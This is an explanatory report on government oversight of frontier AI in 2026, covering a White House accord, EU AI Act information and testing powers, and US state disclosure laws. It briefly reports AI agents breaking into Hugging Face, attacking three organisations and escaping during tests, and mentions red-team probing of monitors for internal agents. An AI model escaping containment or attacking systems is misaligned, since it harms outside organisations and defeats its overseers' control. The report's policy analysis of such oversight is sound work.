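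On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Trump called "self-policing", is voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee review compliance.

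An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without judging whether those controls are strict enough. The accord's value therefore depends on the standards behind it and on who does the checking. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) saw a large loophole in the audits and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements because her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

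By early December the signatories had mostly agreed on dates. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies must also announce by then how they will monitor models and stop them from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly.

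They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. A federal task force that Trump created on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at about the same time.

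## Risk information that AI developers must give to governments

Since 2 August 2026, European Union officials have had the power to examine an advanced AI model without the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act entitles them to the developer's records and, under certain conditions, access to the model itself. Britain and the American federal government still rely on voluntary testing agreements. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws.

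The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American ones. It puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these developers must address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises them. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, test models or recall them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

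### From paperwork to testing

Every developer has to keep a technical file on its model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, which requires the file to describe how the company trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and lets the AI Office ask for it. The file also covers the model's architecture, number of parameters and acceptable uses, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*.

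Developers of systemic-risk models must usually submit a safety report too. This duty comes from a Code of Practice that companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, though there are other ways to show compliance. For each model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and what the company has done about them. The report must specify how the developer intends the model to behave, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes. Since the company writes the report, the AI Office starts from the developer's own view of its model.

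Officials who want to know more can send a request for information. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, a request from the European Commission must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. The developer then has to supply whatever is necessary to judge whether it complies with the Act, but it could reasonably refuse to answer a question about a danger that has no bearing on compliance.

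Article 92 of the EU's AI Act also allows the AI Office to run its own tests on a developer's model. It can do this when the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for these tests. It lets the European Commission demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a deadline and make the company stop recording what the testers do. Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask developers to promise not to record its testers, and METR's staff have employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic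 offered it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object to the experts. Several of the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, now work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. A strict reading of the rule could leave the Commission short of good testers, although the rule does not automatically exclude these organisations.

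A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

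### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers and may well have seen the letters. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training data summary that the EU AI Act requires.

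The leading companies all replied, but by then the Commission had more specific questions, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had attacked three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying an October Euronews report, said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

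On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture. She told ECO and three other Portuguese newsrooms that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

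The European Commission received answers to its requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

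The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but there is no public sign that it has used its power to test a model. It may not be ready to do so. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments in which to examine the most advanced models. Until it has a safe place to run them, a right to their weights is of little use.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, since they happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the developer's duties would begin only after the escape they ought to prevent,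 which would be odd for a safety rule. Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the escapes show the developers failed to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points out that the Act obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks of developing them. If the Commission fines Anthropic or OpenAI, a court will probably have to decide whether the Act applies.

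### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans and report certain facts to the state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they must provide | A safety framework, a report on each new model, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework, reports of incidents within 72 hours, and periodic reports on internal use |
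| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | The framework and the reports on new models | The framework, but not the reports on internal use |
| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |

California's law gives officials no right to test a model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But the law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may worry a company more than the fine.

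Illinois has added independent audits. Legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills in 2025 that combined published safety plans with annual third-party audits. An auditor can compare a company's plan with its internal records, whereas an official who receives only the plan has to take it largely on trust. If the developer picks the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, the auditor has a reason to be lenient because it will want to be hired again.

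### Tobacco, oil and the value of disclosure

California's law followed a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier and stricter AI bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) urged the state to "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular law. They wanted developers to publish more about their data, safety practices and tests. They also wanted independent evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release.

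This advice draws partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where companies had often known more about a danger than the public did. Tobacco companies' own scientists learned a great deal about cancer and nicotine addiction while the companies denied both in public, and most of the companies' internal documents came out only through lawsuits in the 1990s. Exxon's scientists began forecasting global warming in the late 1970s. In 2023, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues found that most of those forecasts had been accurate, although the company had publicly emphasised doubt.

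Disclosing Exxon's forecasts would have shown governments that the company did not believe its own public statements. It would have taught them little about the climate, because the forecasts agreed with what academic climate scientists were publishing at the time. The tobacco documents, however, contained facts that outsiders lacked, such as how manufacturers controlled the dose of nicotine. Frontier AI is closer to tobacco in this respect, because outside researchers cannot repeat a developer's work or study its unreleased models. Regulators could therefore use compelled records to learn both how dangerous a model is and whether the company has been honest about it.

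Company records are less useful to governments when the company does not understand the risks either. Virkkunen suspects that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and governments cannot obtain records that nobody made. A duty to report dangers may also give a company a reason not to look for them. Bommasani and colleagues' proposals for outside evaluators and whistleblowers would help because neither depends on the company's willingness to investigate itself.

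### What assessors still cannot see

Regulators can learn about a model's training data without seeing it. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used, and the AI Office can ask for more detail. The Commission's rules for testing mention source code and weights but not training data. However, they entitle the Commission to any element of a model it needs for an evaluation, so it could argue that this includes training data. Developers would very likely contest that, because they guard their data closely.

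Another gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act generally exempts a model used purely for internal processes if the company does not need it to provide a product or service and it does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses this exemption. The exemption would be hard to apply to a model that writes most of the code for a company's next product, because such a model could be considered either essential to the product or a research tool.

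Even where the law does reach internal models, it leaves developers to decide how much to tell. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that California requires summaries of the risks from internal use and the EU's Code requires a description of that use, but neither specifies what information a developer should disclose. They drew up their own list of questions, including:

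- Of the computing power the company uses to run models for its own work, what share goes to models that do AI research and other sensitive tasks?
- How long do these models work without a person directing them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make a model deceive the systems that monitor it?

These questions are useful because their answers are fairly easy to compare between companies and over time. If a regulator learned that internal models had gone from working unsupervised for minutes to working unsupervised for days, it would know that an accident could do more damage, even if no one had tested the models' abilities.

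None of these laws requires developers to routinely hand over usage logs, which record what people ask a model and what agents do in response. These logs would be the best evidence of actual harm. The AI Office has asked companies how they monitor their models, which should produce descriptions of the monitoring rather than the logs themselves. It could request particular records to check compliance. Regular access to everyone's conversations would be hard to justify because they contain a great deal of private information, but that objection is much weaker for logs of agents in a company's own tests.

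### Weighing secrecy against the need to know

Developers have some sound reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could reveal a company's research strategy, or let competitors learn of a new model long before its release. News that one developer had moved much of its computing power to internal research might lead others to do the same. A description of safeguards could help criminals, or even a misaligned model, get around them. Companies also understandably fear embarrassment, but that does not justify withholding information from a regulator.

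Most of these reasons apply to publishing the information, not to giving it to a government in confidence. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as how an internal model relates to public ones, could go to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay. As evidence that such access is useful, they cite the work of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, so the example shows that inspection can work, but not that a reluctant company would make it easy.

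Model weights are riskier to hand over, because anyone who steals them has the model. A government that held copies from several developers would be an attractive target for spies. The European Commission's rules allow testers to work on the developer's own computers instead, which seems the better choice until the EU's test environments have proved secure. However, testers must then rely on the developer to supply the right version of the model.

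Confidential disclosure also makes the public rely on the regulator's account of the information, as it did for decades with pesticide studies. The Commission's rules generally forbid it to release business secrets obtained in formal proceedings. It can ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy. It can also overrule a claim if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, but it must first give the company at least a week to object.

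No government appears to have published a risk assessment of frontier AI based on records it compelled a developer to hand over. The AI Office did brief an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December the Commission was still reading the companies' replies. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, with the companies' names removed.
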